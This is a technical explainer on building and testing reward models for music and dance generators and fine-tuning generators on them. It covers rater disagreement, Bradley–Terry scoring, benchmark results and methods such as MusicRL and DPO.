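Raters' culture and expertise also affect their judgments. *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation* reports that Indian participants gave dance videos higher scores overall than Western participants did. Pairwise comparisons would remove that difference, but not a preference for one's own tradition. *Toward a neuroaesthetics of interactions*, a review, describes research in which Indian viewers preferred Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, regardless of expertise, while among Western viewers only non-experts preferred ballet. In *The computer,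 A choreographer?*, the gap between ratings of computer-generated and human choreography depended on how much dance experience the raters had.

The company can test for such groups with the votes it already plans to collect. Three votes on each of 1,200 pairs allow 3,600 comparisons between one rater's answer and another's. If half the raters are dancers and the company assigns pairs at random, about 1,720 of these comparisons will be between raters in the same group and 1,880 between raters in different groups. If raters agree with their own group more often than with the other by about five percentage points or more, the groups probably have different tastes. A smaller gap could easily be chance.

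### Three dances and two groups

A perfectly fitted reward model can still select the wrong dance when viewers disagree. Suppose a dance company has three dances, and viewers' enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1.

| Dance | Enjoyment of 60% of viewers | Enjoyment of 40% of viewers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If everyone votes for the dance they enjoy more, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Fine-tuning on these scores would push the generator towards A, which two in five viewers don't enjoy at all. Choosing C instead would lower enjoyment by 0.2 for each viewer in the majority and raise it by 0.8 for each viewer in the minority.

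More votes of the same kind wouldn't help. If both groups enjoyed C at only 0.1, every vote would be the same, but A would be the better choice on average. To tell the two situations apart, the company needs to measure how much people enjoy each dance, such as by asking for a score after each clip. It also has to assume that one viewer's 0.8 means roughly the same as another's, which no rating scale can guarantee.

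The problem is less severe if viewers choose inconsistently between dances they enjoy almost equally. Suppose the probability that a viewer chooses one dance over another is the logistic function of five times the difference in their enjoyment. The majority, who like A only slightly more than C, would choose A over C 73% of the time, while the minority would choose C 98% of the time. C would beat A by 55 to 45 and B by 70 to 30, so the reward model would put C first. Inconsistency in close choices gives the votes some information about how strongly viewers feel. The company could lose that information if it trained its raters to answer consistently.

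### Separate scores for separate qualities

Raters who disagree about which of two dances is better may still agree about each dance's qualities. One may have chosen the dance with better timing and the other the dance with more daring movement. Asking about each quality separately, as Huang and colleagues did for fidelity and musicality, would show this. If each answer takes five seconds, one extra question on all 3,600 judgements adds five hours of rater time and $100.

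*MR-FlowDPO* supports using separate scores for music, though its scores come from automatic scorers instead of new ratings. The system uses these scores to build training pairs and also includes them in the prompt. In a human study, listeners preferred its music to music from strong competing systems on audio quality, text match and musicality. The study doesn't show that separate scores handle disagreement, because the system was not adapted to different listeners.

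Lay raters may also be unable to answer the questions separately. Zamparo, Zorzi and colleagues (2015), in *Is Beauty in the Eyes of the Beholder?*, asked experts and non-experts to judge the technique and beauty of Tai Chi performances. Both groups could tell a good performance from a mediocre one, but only the experts distinguished technique from beauty. If the company's lay raters are similar, they will give much the same answer to both questions. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts, which is often what the raters originally disagreed about.

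### A model for each person or group

The weights can instead vary from person to person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns from a user's choices how much weight to give each of several existing scorers for generated images. Changing the weights changed the style of the images even with the same prompt. Because the method learns only a few numbers per person, it should need few ratings, but it can't represent a taste, such as a love of angular movement, that none of the scorers measures.

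*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a more flexible method. The reward model uses a few pairs the user has already judged to describe the qualities that user seems to care about, then evaluates new images by those qualities. It needs no extra training for each user. In music, *PAG-Agent* (2026) builds a profile of a listener's taste from their listening history and uses it to write instructions for the generator. Listening histories take no rating time, but people may play a song because it suits their commute. Few people have a comparable record of the dances they have watched.

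Personal models could in theory be much more accurate than shared ones. In the earlier example, where raters repeat 80% of their answers, a perfect personal model would be right 89% of the time and a perfect shared model at most 72%. The measured gains are much smaller. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) compares PAMELA, a personalised reward model for images, with HPSv3, a strong general one. PAMELA predicted individual users' choices 66.3% of the time and HPSv3 64.3%. Some of that difference may not come from personalisation, because PAMELA also predicted average opinion better. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) goes further and has people judge the personalised images. Its results favour personalisation, but only ten experts took part.

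A dance company has an additional problem, because its audience is not its 24 raters. An app that makes dances for one viewer at a time could ask each new user to judge ten pairs, which would take about four minutes, but a theatre shows everyone the same dance. If the two groups in the example came on different nights, the company could show A to one and B to the other, and everyone's enjoyment would be 1. If both groups came on the same night, C would still be the best choice.

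Group models are more practical for a touring company, which may know that one venue attracts dancers and another attracts families. They need less data from each person, but the judgements still have to be split between them. With 12 raters in each group, each model would have 1,800 judgements instead of 3,600. Fitting separate models is worth this loss of data only if the raters agree clearly more within groups than between them.

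### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can also represent disagreement without knowing which group each rater belongs to. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) proposes predicting a distribution of scores for each item instead of a single number. Differences in scores caused by information the model lacks, such as who is rating, widen this distribution. In the example, A's distribution would have 60% of viewers at 1 and 40% at 0, while C's would have everyone at 0.8. The company could then rank dances by the highest score that at least nine in ten viewers would match or exceed, which is 0 for A and 0.8 for C.

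The spread is harder to learn than the average. A 60–40 vote could come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes or from an audience that hardly cares either way, and votes on a single pair can't show which. The company should therefore record who gave each answer, which it can do at no extra cost. If there are two groups, the same people will keep voting together on different pairs, whereas indifferent voters will split differently each time. Each person judges only 150 of the 1,200 pairs, so two raters will have only about 13 pairs in common on average. The pattern will therefore be hard to see for individuals but clearer for larger groups.

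A cautious ranking also gives low scores to dances that divide an audience, even if many people love them, so the company could end up with a merely inoffensive repertoire. If it wants some dances that a few people adore, it can use the predicted spread to find them and keep them in the programme.

### Protecting the least satisfied group

The company could choose the dance with the highest score from its least satisfied group, instead of the one with the highest average enjoyment. In the example, the lowest group score is 0 for A and B and 0.8 for C, so the company would choose C. This rule prevents a majority from getting its first choice by making everyone else worse off, and the company doesn't need to know how large each group is.

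The rule can also give a tiny group control of the result. Suppose one viewer in a hundred gets no enjoyment from A, B or C, and everyone, including that viewer, enjoys a dull fourth dance, D, at 0.2. The rule would choose D, although C would give an average of about 0.79. The company also measures small groups least accurately. If only two of the 24 raters belong to a group, one careless rating session could make that group's enjoyment look far too low and change what the generator learns. The company could protect only groups above a certain size, such as a tenth of its audience, but it would have to choose that threshold itself because the ratings don't determine it.

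## Fitting the reward model and testing it

The dance company now has 3,600 votes on 1,200 pairs of dances and has to use them to build a function that can score dances nobody has rated. It needs a way to measure how badly a set of scores fits the votes, and a neural network that can learn to produce scores with a better fit. It then has to check the scores on new dances with several tests, because a reward model can pass one and fail another.

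### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If clip A scores s(A) and clip B scores s(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The project page for the music reward model TuneJury, *Music, scored the way listeners compare it*, plays two clips that MusicGen-medium, a token model, made from the same request for a dark trance track with accordion. TuneJury scores the first clip +1.71 and the second +0.05. The gap of 1.66 implies a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.66), or about 84%, that a listener prefers the first clip.

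Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. If the votes are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss, a number that developers train the model to reduce. Each vote therefore adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the rater chose. A vote for the first accordion clip adds −log 0.84, or 0.17, and a vote for the second adds −log 0.16, or 1.83. If the model gave every pair even odds, each vote would add 0.69.

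Each vote raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite result. A vote for the first accordion clip widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to 0.16, and a vote for the second narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.84. If 84 of 100 listeners choose the first clip, these changes cancel (84 × 0.16 = 16 × 0.84) and the gap stays at 1.66, so its size reflects the share of votes.

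With three votes per pair, the loss for a 2–1 result is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log 2, or 0.69. A 3–0 result has no such minimum, because a wider gap always lowers the loss a little. TuneJury's gaps reach 10 on pairs of songs whose expert ratings already differed clearly. The company can limit the growth of these gaps by setting some pairs aside and stopping training when the loss on them no longer falls, as Kim, Lee and colleagues did for TuneJury.

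### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores, the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The votes therefore can't determine where zero is, and a score of +1.71 doesn't mean that a clip is good. Scores from different reward models, or from different versions of the same one, aren't comparable either.

The same problem arises between songs. The company's raters only compare dances made for the same song, so adding 3 to the score of every dance for one waltz would leave the loss unchanged. The network's scores will still seem to rank the waltz dances against dances for a techno song, but the raters never compared them. The company can therefore use the scores to choose among dances for one song, but shouldn't use them to decide which songs its generator handles best.

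### Building the network

Cideron and colleagues started their reward model from the weights of the generator, MusicLM, and trained it to output a single score from a prompt and a clip's tokens. They used 285,000 of the public's choices for training and kept 15,000 for testing. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 pairs, so the network saw each pair about once. When they started from random weights instead, the model did no better than chance. MusicLM's weights already captured what music is. Without them, the model had to learn both that and what people like from votes that each carry at most one bit of information about two 20-second clips.

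TuneJury needs far fewer votes because it relies on existing networks called encoders, which summarise a clip as a list of numbers. One encoder, CLAP, learned to match sounds with written descriptions, and provides 512 numbers for the audio and 512 for the prompt. Another, MERT, learned from music without labels and provides 1,024. A small network called a head, with 2.8 million adjustable weights, turns these 2,048 numbers into a score. Kim, Lee and colleagues trained only the head, on 17,554 pairs. This training takes minutes on one mid-range graphics processor.

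The disadvantage is that votes can't restore anything the encoders discard. For example, MERT's numbers are averages over the whole clip, so they lose much of a long song's development. The choice of encoder also mattered more than the choice of votes. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced both encoders with MuQ-MuLan and kept the votes the same, results improved on four of five outside tests. Adding or removing one of their four datasets made less difference.

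*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* trains its reward model, MotionCritic, from scratch on the MotionPercept choices. The model's input has 75 numbers per frame, three for each of 24 joint rotations and three for the body's position. A three-layer transformer (the kind of network used in language models) processes all 60 frames, and a small network turns the average of its output over time into a score. MotionCritic trained on 46,740 pairs, about a sixth as many as MusicRL's reward model. Training from scratch probably worked because 60 frames of joint rotations are much simpler than 20 seconds of sound, and because faults such as jitter show up directly in the rotations. The dance company is asking about enjoyment and has only 1,200 pairs, so starting from a pretrained motion encoder or from its own generator would be safer.

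### Learning from ratings instead

Other reward models learn from absolute ratings. They predict a single clip's mean opinion score, which is the average of its raters' scores, and are usually trained to minimize the squared error. Meta's Audiobox-Aesthetics separately scores production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. The reward model released with SongEval predicts scores for the five qualities that its musicians rated. Cideron and colleagues' sound-quality scorer also learns from absolute ratings. These scores have a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every clip that scores below 3 out of 5, which isn't possible with a model fitted only to comparisons.

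Kim, Lee and colleagues chose comparisons for TuneJury partly because raters use scales differently, but their results give little evidence that comparisons produce a better reward model than careful ratings by experts. SongEval's model, trained on ratings of at most 2,399 songs, beat the released version of TuneJury on all four parts of a shared benchmark. SongEval's model used an encoder from the MuQ family, which may explain some of its lead. When TuneJury used MuQ-MuLan, it beat SongEval's model on two parts and lost on the other two.

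Developers can also train a reward model on both comparisons and ratings. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, CMI-RM. For a compared pair, training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the raw scores. For a rated clip, it first converts the raw score s to 2 × tanh(0.2s) + 3, which always lies between 1 and 5, and then penalises the squared difference from the rating. A raw score of 0 becomes 3 and a raw score of 5 becomes about 4.5. Training also adjusts the conversion slightly. If the dance company asks its raters to score each clip as well as choose between clips, it can use both answers in this way.

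### Labels made by another model

Human votes are expensive, so Ma and colleagues first trained CMI-RM on judgements by Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose AI model that accepts audio. They had it compare 129,545 pairs, separately for musicality and for fit to the prompt, and then repeat each comparison with the clips in the opposite order. The order affected the answers. The clips labelled A won 52% of musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. Ma and colleagues kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which neither answer changed when the order was reversed. This filter can't remove a consistent bias towards some kind of music.

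They then fine-tuned CMI-RM on 6,647 human judgements, both comparisons and ratings. To find out whether the machine-made labels had helped, they ran a smaller experiment that used human comparisons but not ratings, and tested the results on 500 pairs. The model chose the more musical clip in 75.0% of pairs after training only on human comparisons, and in 71.0% after training only on machine-made labels. Training on the machine-made labels first and then on the human comparisons gave 75.2%, practically no gain over human comparisons alone.

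Early in training on machine-made labels, the model was overconfident. Its loss on human-judged pairs could exceed 1.2, well above the 0.69 it would get by giving every clip a 50% chance, because it gave very low probabilities to some of the clips people chose. Ma and colleagues fixed this with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the winning clip at 90% instead of 100%. Accuracy after both stages then rose to 77.8%, only 14 more correct pairs out of 500 than with human comparisons alone, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The gain was larger for fit to the prompt, from 69.3% to 74.0%. The benefit levelled off at about 64,000 machine-made labels.

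The human judgements had a large effect. Qwen3-Omni agreed with people about musicality in 60% of the test pairs, and the finished CMI-RM agreed in 78%. After the human stage, CMI-RM matched its teacher's choices only 64% of the time, so it wasn't just copying them. The dance company could similarly train its model first on MotionPercept's published choices, or on automatically ranked dances like those of Wang and colleagues, and then on its own votes. Because the first stage would only cover faults, the model would have to learn everything about enjoyment from the company's 1,200 pairs.

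### Accuracy on pairs the model hasn't seen

The basic test is to set some pairs aside before training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the clip people chose. MusicRL's reward model was right on 60% of its pairs, TuneJury on 70.9% and MotionCritic on 85.1%. The three sets of pairs differed so much in difficulty that these percentages can't be used to rank the models.

With the same weights, TuneJury was right on 67.4% of the AIME pairs, 71.8% of the MusicPrefs pairs and 90.8% of the SongEval pairs. SongEval was easy because Kim, Lee and colleagues left out its close pairs. Even a version trained without SongEval data was right on 81.5% of the SongEval pairs. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard pairs within this one study is therefore larger than the gap between the headline figures for MusicRL and TuneJury.

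MusicRL's reward model had the hardest pairs to judge, because visitors chose by taste between two clips from the same generator. Its 60% accuracy may be close to the limit set by disagreement between raters. MotionCritic only had to detect faults, and the annotators nearly always agreed on those.

A more useful comparison is with a simpler method on the same pairs. On the MusicLM votes, the reward model was about seven points more accurate than predicted sound quality alone. MotionCritic was about 13 points more accurate than the best simple rule, which checks the body's contact with the ground and was right on 71.8% of pairs. On AIME, TuneJury's 67.4% was only two points above SongEval's model, which had never trained on AIME votes. When TuneJury also trained without them, its accuracy fell to 62.5%, below SongEval's model, so its advantage on AIME came from having seen votes from the same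 study.

Results also depend on how developers divide the data into training and test sets. MotionCritic's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.1% when the pairs in the two sets came from different annotators, so part of the first figure reflected particular annotators' habits. Songs or dances that appear in both sets cause a similar problem, because the network can memorize them. To avoid this, Kim, Lee and colleagues assigned each SongEval song to one set and discarded pairs whose songs were in different sets, which reduced 3,760 pairs to 2,986.

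The dance company will have trouble getting enough data for such strict tests. If it holds out 200 pairs from songs not used in training and measures 70% accuracy, the true figure could be between about 64% and 76%. If it also tests on new raters, by holding out a sixth of the songs and four of its 24 raters, only about 100 votes will involve both a new song and a new rater. That is enough to detect a useless model but not to choose between two decent ones.

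### Whether the size of the gap means anything

Accuracy doesn't take into account how far apart two clips' scores are. But that gap implies a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring clip. Developers can check these probabilities by grouping test pairs by score gap and counting how often people preferred the higher-scoring clip in each group. Six of the ten groups that Kim, Lee and colleagues report for TuneJury are below, each with just over 200 pairs.

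| Gap between scores | Predicted wins for the higher score | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.13 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.40 to 0.56 | 62% | 66% |
| 0.95 to 1.22 | 75% | 77% |
| 1.22 to 1.67 | 80% | 82% |
| 1.67 to 2.64 | 88% | 81% |
| 2.64 to 10 | 97% | 97% |

The probabilities are fairly accurate. Sampling error alone could explain most of the differences, though the model looks overconfident in the fifth group. When the gap is below 0.13, a developer who picks the higher-scoring clip does no better than picking at random.

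The accordion clips, with a gap of 1.66, belong to the group in which the higher-scoring clip won 82% of the time. The 84% estimate may still be too high, because MusicGen-medium made both accordion clips, whereas in most test pairs the model could benefit from recognising the better generator.

MotionCritic was right more often when the gap between its scores for two motions was larger, but the gaps make poor probabilities. Figures in *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* imply that it was right on about 59% of pairs with a gap below 0.73 and about 89% of the rest. In its worst error, it scored the motion that people preferred 11.73 points below the other, which under the Bradley–Terry model means odds of more than 100,000 to one against the annotators' choice. Its average loss was 0.55, while a model that was right 85% of the time and always gave its choice a probability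 of 85% would have a loss of 0.42. The dance company could use scores like these to rank dances, but it shouldn't treat a gap as the share of an audience that would agree.

### New generators

A reward model may have learned little beyond the generators in its training data. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this with Music Arena votes cast after TuneJury's training data ended. TuneJury predicted 71.9% of votes correctly on 1,340 earlier Music Arena pairs it hadn't trained on, but only 53.7% on 799 pairs from February and March 2026, barely better than chance. CMI-RM's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.1%. TuneJury's accuracy rose to 64.0% in April.

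Part of the drop may come from harder choices, since newer generators are probably closer to one another in quality. In April, 35% of visitors declared a tie or said that both clips were bad. But some of TuneJury's errors were systematic. When visitors voted against a new generator called ACE-Step, TuneJury scored ACE-Step's clip higher 74% of the time. When they voted for MusicGen-medium, it scored the other clip higher 84% of the time. Among the new pairs with a score gap above 1.2, the higher-scoring clip won only 62% of the time, compared with 80% or more in the earlier tests. Once developers know about a consistent bias for or against a generator, they can correct it with a few new votes.

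MotionCritic transferred better to new data. It was trained on movements generated by MDM, but still agreed with a new annotator 81.4% of the time on movements from FLAME, a generator trained on different data. It also worked on real motion capture, which was not in its training data. The research team divided 1,190 real recordings into five groups by score, and five new people mostly preferred those in the higher-scoring groups. The lowest-scoring group contained recordings with real defects. A reward model for faults transfers more easily than one for taste, perhaps because a broken movement looks broken whichever system produced it.

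This test matters even if a company never plans to change generators, because fine-tuning will change the clips the reward model has to score.

### Silence, noise and a high beep

Some tests need no raters because the right answer is obvious. Kim, Lee and colleagues used TuneJury to score ten-second recordings of silence, noise and plain tones, and compared them with 20 real pieces of music. The real pieces averaged −0.18 and ranged from −1.39 to +1.05. White noise scored around −4, far below all of them.

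The other results are less reassuring. Silence scored −1.05, higher than at least one real piece of music. A steady tone at 1,760 Hz, a high beep, scored −0.07, slightly above the average real piece. Kim, Lee and colleagues consider the scores good enough for a rough filter, provided that users set the threshold using their own music. That seems right for removing noisy recordings from a collection, but training a generator to raise the score is much more worrying, because it might learn to produce sounds like the beep.

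When Kim, Lee and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of white noise into eight clips of real music, the average score fell steadily from −0.10 to −2.62, as expected. Playing the clips backwards lowered the average from −0.10 to −0.74, so the model responds to the order of events. The first second of each clip scored −0.75 on average, compared with −0.10 for the full ten seconds, so developers should compare clips of equal length.

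MotionCritic passed a similar test, generally ranking real movements above copies with random noise added to the joints. But its scores changed abruptly with small changes in movement, which could make them hard to use for training a generator. It also gave very low scores to some real recordings in which people appeared to defy gravity because the objects they were handling had not been recorded. It might also give a low score to a dancer being lifted if the data leaves out the partner.

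The dance company can run equivalent tests in an afternoon by scoring a dancer who stands still, a dancer who trembles, a good dance played backwards and a good dance paired with the wrong song. The motionless dancer is the most important test, because standing still avoids most of the faults that raters complain about.

### Removing part of the input

Another way to find out what a reward model relies on is to retrain it with part of its input removed. When Cideron and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy hardly changed, but cropping the audio lowered it from 60% to 56%. Sound quality is usually much the same throughout a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. They therefore concluded that the model, and presumably the voters, responded to musical qualities that take longer to hear.

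The result for the prompt is harder to interpret. Visitors may not have cared whether the music matched their request, or the network may have failed to detect whether it did. Cideron and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because their automatic measure of fit to the prompt barely predicted the votes. But the same model generated both clips in a pair from the same prompt, so the clips may have matched it about equally well. Visitors would then have had little reason to prefer one clip for its fit to the prompt, even if they cared about it.

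TuneJury's predictions also depend almost entirely on the audio. The versions with and without the prompt chose differently on only 169 of 2,035 test pairs, and the version with the prompt was right on 89 of those, hardly more than half. A version that received only the prompt was right 51.5% of the time. It could hardly have done better, because two clips made from the same prompt give it identical input, but Kim, Lee and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the signal comes from the audio. Removing MERT, like removing the prompt, made no measurable difference.

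The dance company can test its reward model by removing the music from the input. If the model is just as accurate without it, its scores depend on movement alone, and fine-tuning won't reward the generator for dances that keep time with the music. The company would then need more pairs in which the dances differ mainly in how well they fit the song.

### A shared benchmark

Accuracy depends so much on the test pairs that reward models can only be compared fairly on the same ones. Ma and colleagues assembled CMI-RewardBench for this purpose, using four sets of data. PAM has 500 clips and MusicEval has 413, all with average human ratings. Music Arena contributes 1,340 pairs with a clear winner. CMI-Pref adds 500 new pairs, divided equally among four kinds of prompt: text alone, text with lyrics, text with a reference recording, and text with both.

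For the rated clips, the benchmark measures how closely the model's ranking matches the ranking from human ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For pairs, it measures accuracy. The table gives results for musicality. Kim, Lee and colleagues added the TuneJury rows in June 2026. An asterisk marks a model trained on other data from the same source, which gives it an advantage.

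| Model | PAM | MusicEval | Music Arena | CMI-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM, fine-tuned on CMI-Pref | 0.70 | 0.73 | 71.4% | 77.8%* |
| CMI-RM, fine-tuned on CMI-Pref and MusicEval | 0.66 | 0.83* | 73.4% | 78.2%* |
| SongEval's model | 0.70 | 0.69 | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | 0.61 | 0.67 | 71.9%* | 71.4% |
| TuneJury with MuQ-MuLan | 0.61 | 0.78 | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.60 | 0.60 | 68.9% | 65.8% |
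| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.49 | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.41 | 0.31 | 59.6% | 60.4% |

No model scores highest on every test, and many of the differences are tiny. On Music Arena, SongEval's model judges only six more pairs correctly, out of 1,340, than the second version of CMI-RM. The specialised models beat the general-purpose ones, which had no training on these preferences. However, the general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

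CMI-RM scores 78.2% on CMI-Pref, which is higher than the 75.2% agreement between the original labels and a second round of human annotation. A reward model's maximum score can exceed the agreement between raters, but this result suggests there isn't much room for improvement on this part of the benchmark.

The specialised models have a smaller advantage in judging fit to the prompt. On CMI-Pref pairs without a reference recording, a version of CLAP adapted to music was right 70.4% of the time just by measuring the similarity between text and audio, while CMI-RM reached at most 70.2%. With a reference recording, CMI-RM reached 79.2%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CMI-RM's separate scores for musicality and fit have a correlation of 0.85, so a developer who raises one will usually raise the other, whether or not the music follows the prompt more closely.

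Ma and colleagues used listeners to test how well a reward model chooses between clips from one generator, which the Music Arena results don't show. They made ten clips per prompt with each of two small generators, had CMI-RM select the best of three or the best of ten, and asked people to compare the selections. Choosing from more clips didn't always produce music people liked better. For one of the generators, Stable Audio Open Small, there was little difference between the best of three and the best of ten.

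## Fine-tuning a music generator on the reward

Fine-tuning changes the generator so that its clips score higher without the repeated sampling that best-of-N selection requires. Most methods weigh the reward against how much the generator has changed, because the reward model is less reliable on clips very different from those that people rated.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, developers look for the generator that maximises

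average reward − β × KL divergence from the original generator,

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that this objective applies to any family of generator.

The best generator makes each clip with probability

original probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For any generator, the objective equals β log Z minus β times that generator's KL divergence from the one in the formula. The first term is the same for every generator, and a divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means that the two generators are identical.

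Suppose the original generator makes only two clips for some prompt, A and B, equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. At β = 1, the fine-tuned generator makes A 60% of the time, as often as raters choose it. At β = 0.5, it makes A 69% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds of making A rather than B are exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so it makes A 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who prefer B would then rarely hear it, even though the reward model predicts raters' preferences correctly.

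At this setting, the penalty does little to keep B in the generator's output. The 98–2 split raises the objective by 0.135 points over the original generator, and dropping B would raise it by 0.133.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because Z absorbs it, so it doesn't matter here that votes don't determine the scores' zero point. But multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so an overconfident reward model changes the generator more than its developers intended. A value of β that works with one reward model is also a poor guide to the right value for another.

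By the same formula, a small β can make a rare clip dominate the output. Suppose the original generator makes a certain clip once in a million tries, and the clip scores two points above all the others, which score the same. At β = 1, its probability rises to about seven in a million. At β = 0.1, it rises to 99.8%, so the generator makes almost nothing else, even if the reward model gave that clip a high score by mistake.

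Developers can't compute Z, because they would have to score every clip the generator could make. Instead, they move the generator towards the solution in small steps. The main methods differ in how they choose those steps.

### Policy gradients and MusicRL

MusicRL used a policy gradient, which adjusts a token model's choices according to the reward for the finished clip. It dates from 2024 and built on MusicLM, a 2023 generator, so its results are an outdated measure of what music generators can do.

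At each step, the generator made a 30-second clip for each caption it received. A reward model scored the clip, and a second network, the baseline, predicted that score from the tokens generated so far. If the baseline predicted 0.5, training made the clip's tokens slightly more likely after a score of 0.6 and less likely after a score of 0.4. Without a baseline, a reward that is always positive would raise the probability of every sampled clip, just more for good clips than for bad ones. These updates would be correct on average, but so noisy that training would need many more clips.

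Cideron and colleagues weighted the KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, which corresponds to β = α/(1 − α). Training required only text captions, not recordings. Most of the captions came from 4 million sentences that a language model had written about 150,000 popular songs, and the team added the 300,000 prompts that MusicLM's users had typed.

The team made three fine-tuned generators:

- MusicRL-R trained on two automatic scores, one for sound quality and one, called MuLan, for how well the music fits the text. After 10,000 steps, predicted quality had risen from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5 and the MuLan score from 0.58 to 0.71.
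- MusicRL-U trained on the reward model fitted to the public's votes, and the team kept the version from step 2,000. Training on this reward also raised predicted sound quality to about 4, while the MuLan score slipped to 0.55.
- MusicRL-RU started from MusicRL-R and trained for another 1,000 steps on the public's votes, with the KL penalty measured from MusicRL-R.

Training on all three rewards at once worked less well than this sequence. Cideron and colleagues suspect that the rewards need different amounts of training, since training on the automatic scores took about 10,000 steps, while training on the votes led to over-optimisation before 2,000.

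The listening test used 101 prompts, written to cover a balanced range of genres. Three raters judged each pair of clips, which gave 303 judgements per comparison. The raters had more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 based on its fit to the prompt, sound quality and overall appeal.

| Generator | Wins over MusicLM, ties excluded | Average score |
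|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | 87% | 3.82 |

MusicRL-R won 65% of all judgements, tied 22% and lost 13%, so leaving out ties makes its win rate look higher. The gains are still too large to be due to chance.

MusicRL-U, trained on the 300,000 votes alone, did no better than MusicRL-R, trained on two automatic scores. The comparison somewhat favoured MusicRL-R, because raters were told to consider fit and sound quality, which it had been trained on. The raters were also different people from the voters, as Cideron and colleagues acknowledge. The votes did add something the automatic scores lacked, since MusicRL-RU, trained on both, beat MusicRL-R in 66% of decided judgements. It also beat MusicRL-U in 62%.

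The reward model probably overestimated the improvement. During training on the votes, the average score rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 points means that 95% of listeners should prefer the new clip, but MusicRL-U won only 74% of decided judgements. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because different people judged the clips and the tested version may not have had the highest score.

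### Direct preference optimisation

A policy gradient needs a steady supply of new clips, a reward model to score them and a baseline. DPO needs only pairs of clips that somebody has already ranked. Its derivation starts from the formula for the best generator and solves it for the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability/original probability) + β log Z.

Z is the same for any two clips made from the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference then depends only on the two clips' probabilities under the new and original generators. Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the generator to make the votes as probable as possible, just as they would fit a reward model. With the 60–40 vote and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's is 58 times what it was under the original generator. DPO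 therefore gives the same 98–2 split.

When the vote on a pair is unanimous, as it always is with only one vote, the gap has no limit, just as when fitting a reward model. Training then keeps pushing B's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β, unless the developers stop training early or take small steps.

Token models suit DPO because they can compute the exact probabilities of their outputs. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* describes a model trained with DPO on rankings by the team's experts. It reports that the model came third on a preliminary public leaderboard for songs, behind Suno V5.5 and Mureka. The leaderboard position reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

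### MR-FlowDPO

A flow-matching model can't quickly compute a clip's probability, so *MR-FlowDPO* instead uses the generator's error in predicting how to get from a noisy version of the clip to the clean one. A small error means the generator would make clips like this one. The loss falls if the fine-tuned generator's error, relative to the original generator's, drops on the preferred clip or rises on the rejected one. The paper sets β to 2,000, which can't be compared with the values above because this β multiplies squared errors instead of logarithms of probabilities.

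To make the pairs, the team generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 captions and scored all 320,000 clips for fit to the text, production quality and musical consistency. The consistency score measures how confidently HuBERT, a network the team had trained to fill in missing passages of music, assigns each moment of a clip to one of 1,024 types of sound. Silence and noise also scored highly on consistency, so the team excluded clips with very high scores as well as very low ones.

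The preferred clip in a pair had to lead on one score by a wider margin than in 95% of possible pairs, and on the other two by at least the median margin. This rule stops the generator from learning to trade one quality for another. The team also wrote the preferred clip's three scores into the prompt during training, and asked for scores in the top 1% when generating new music.

Five annotators judged each of 100 pairs. The table gives the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

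| Comparison | Overall | Sound quality | Fit to prompt | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model against its original | +25 ± 12 | +12 ± 12 | +24 ± 12 | +20 ± 12 |
| Small model against MusicGen | +2 ± 12 | +17 ± 10 | −3 ± 10 | +3 ± 11 |
| Large model against its original, MelodyFlow | +17 ± 10 | +43 ± 11 | +2 ± 9 | +17 ± 10 |

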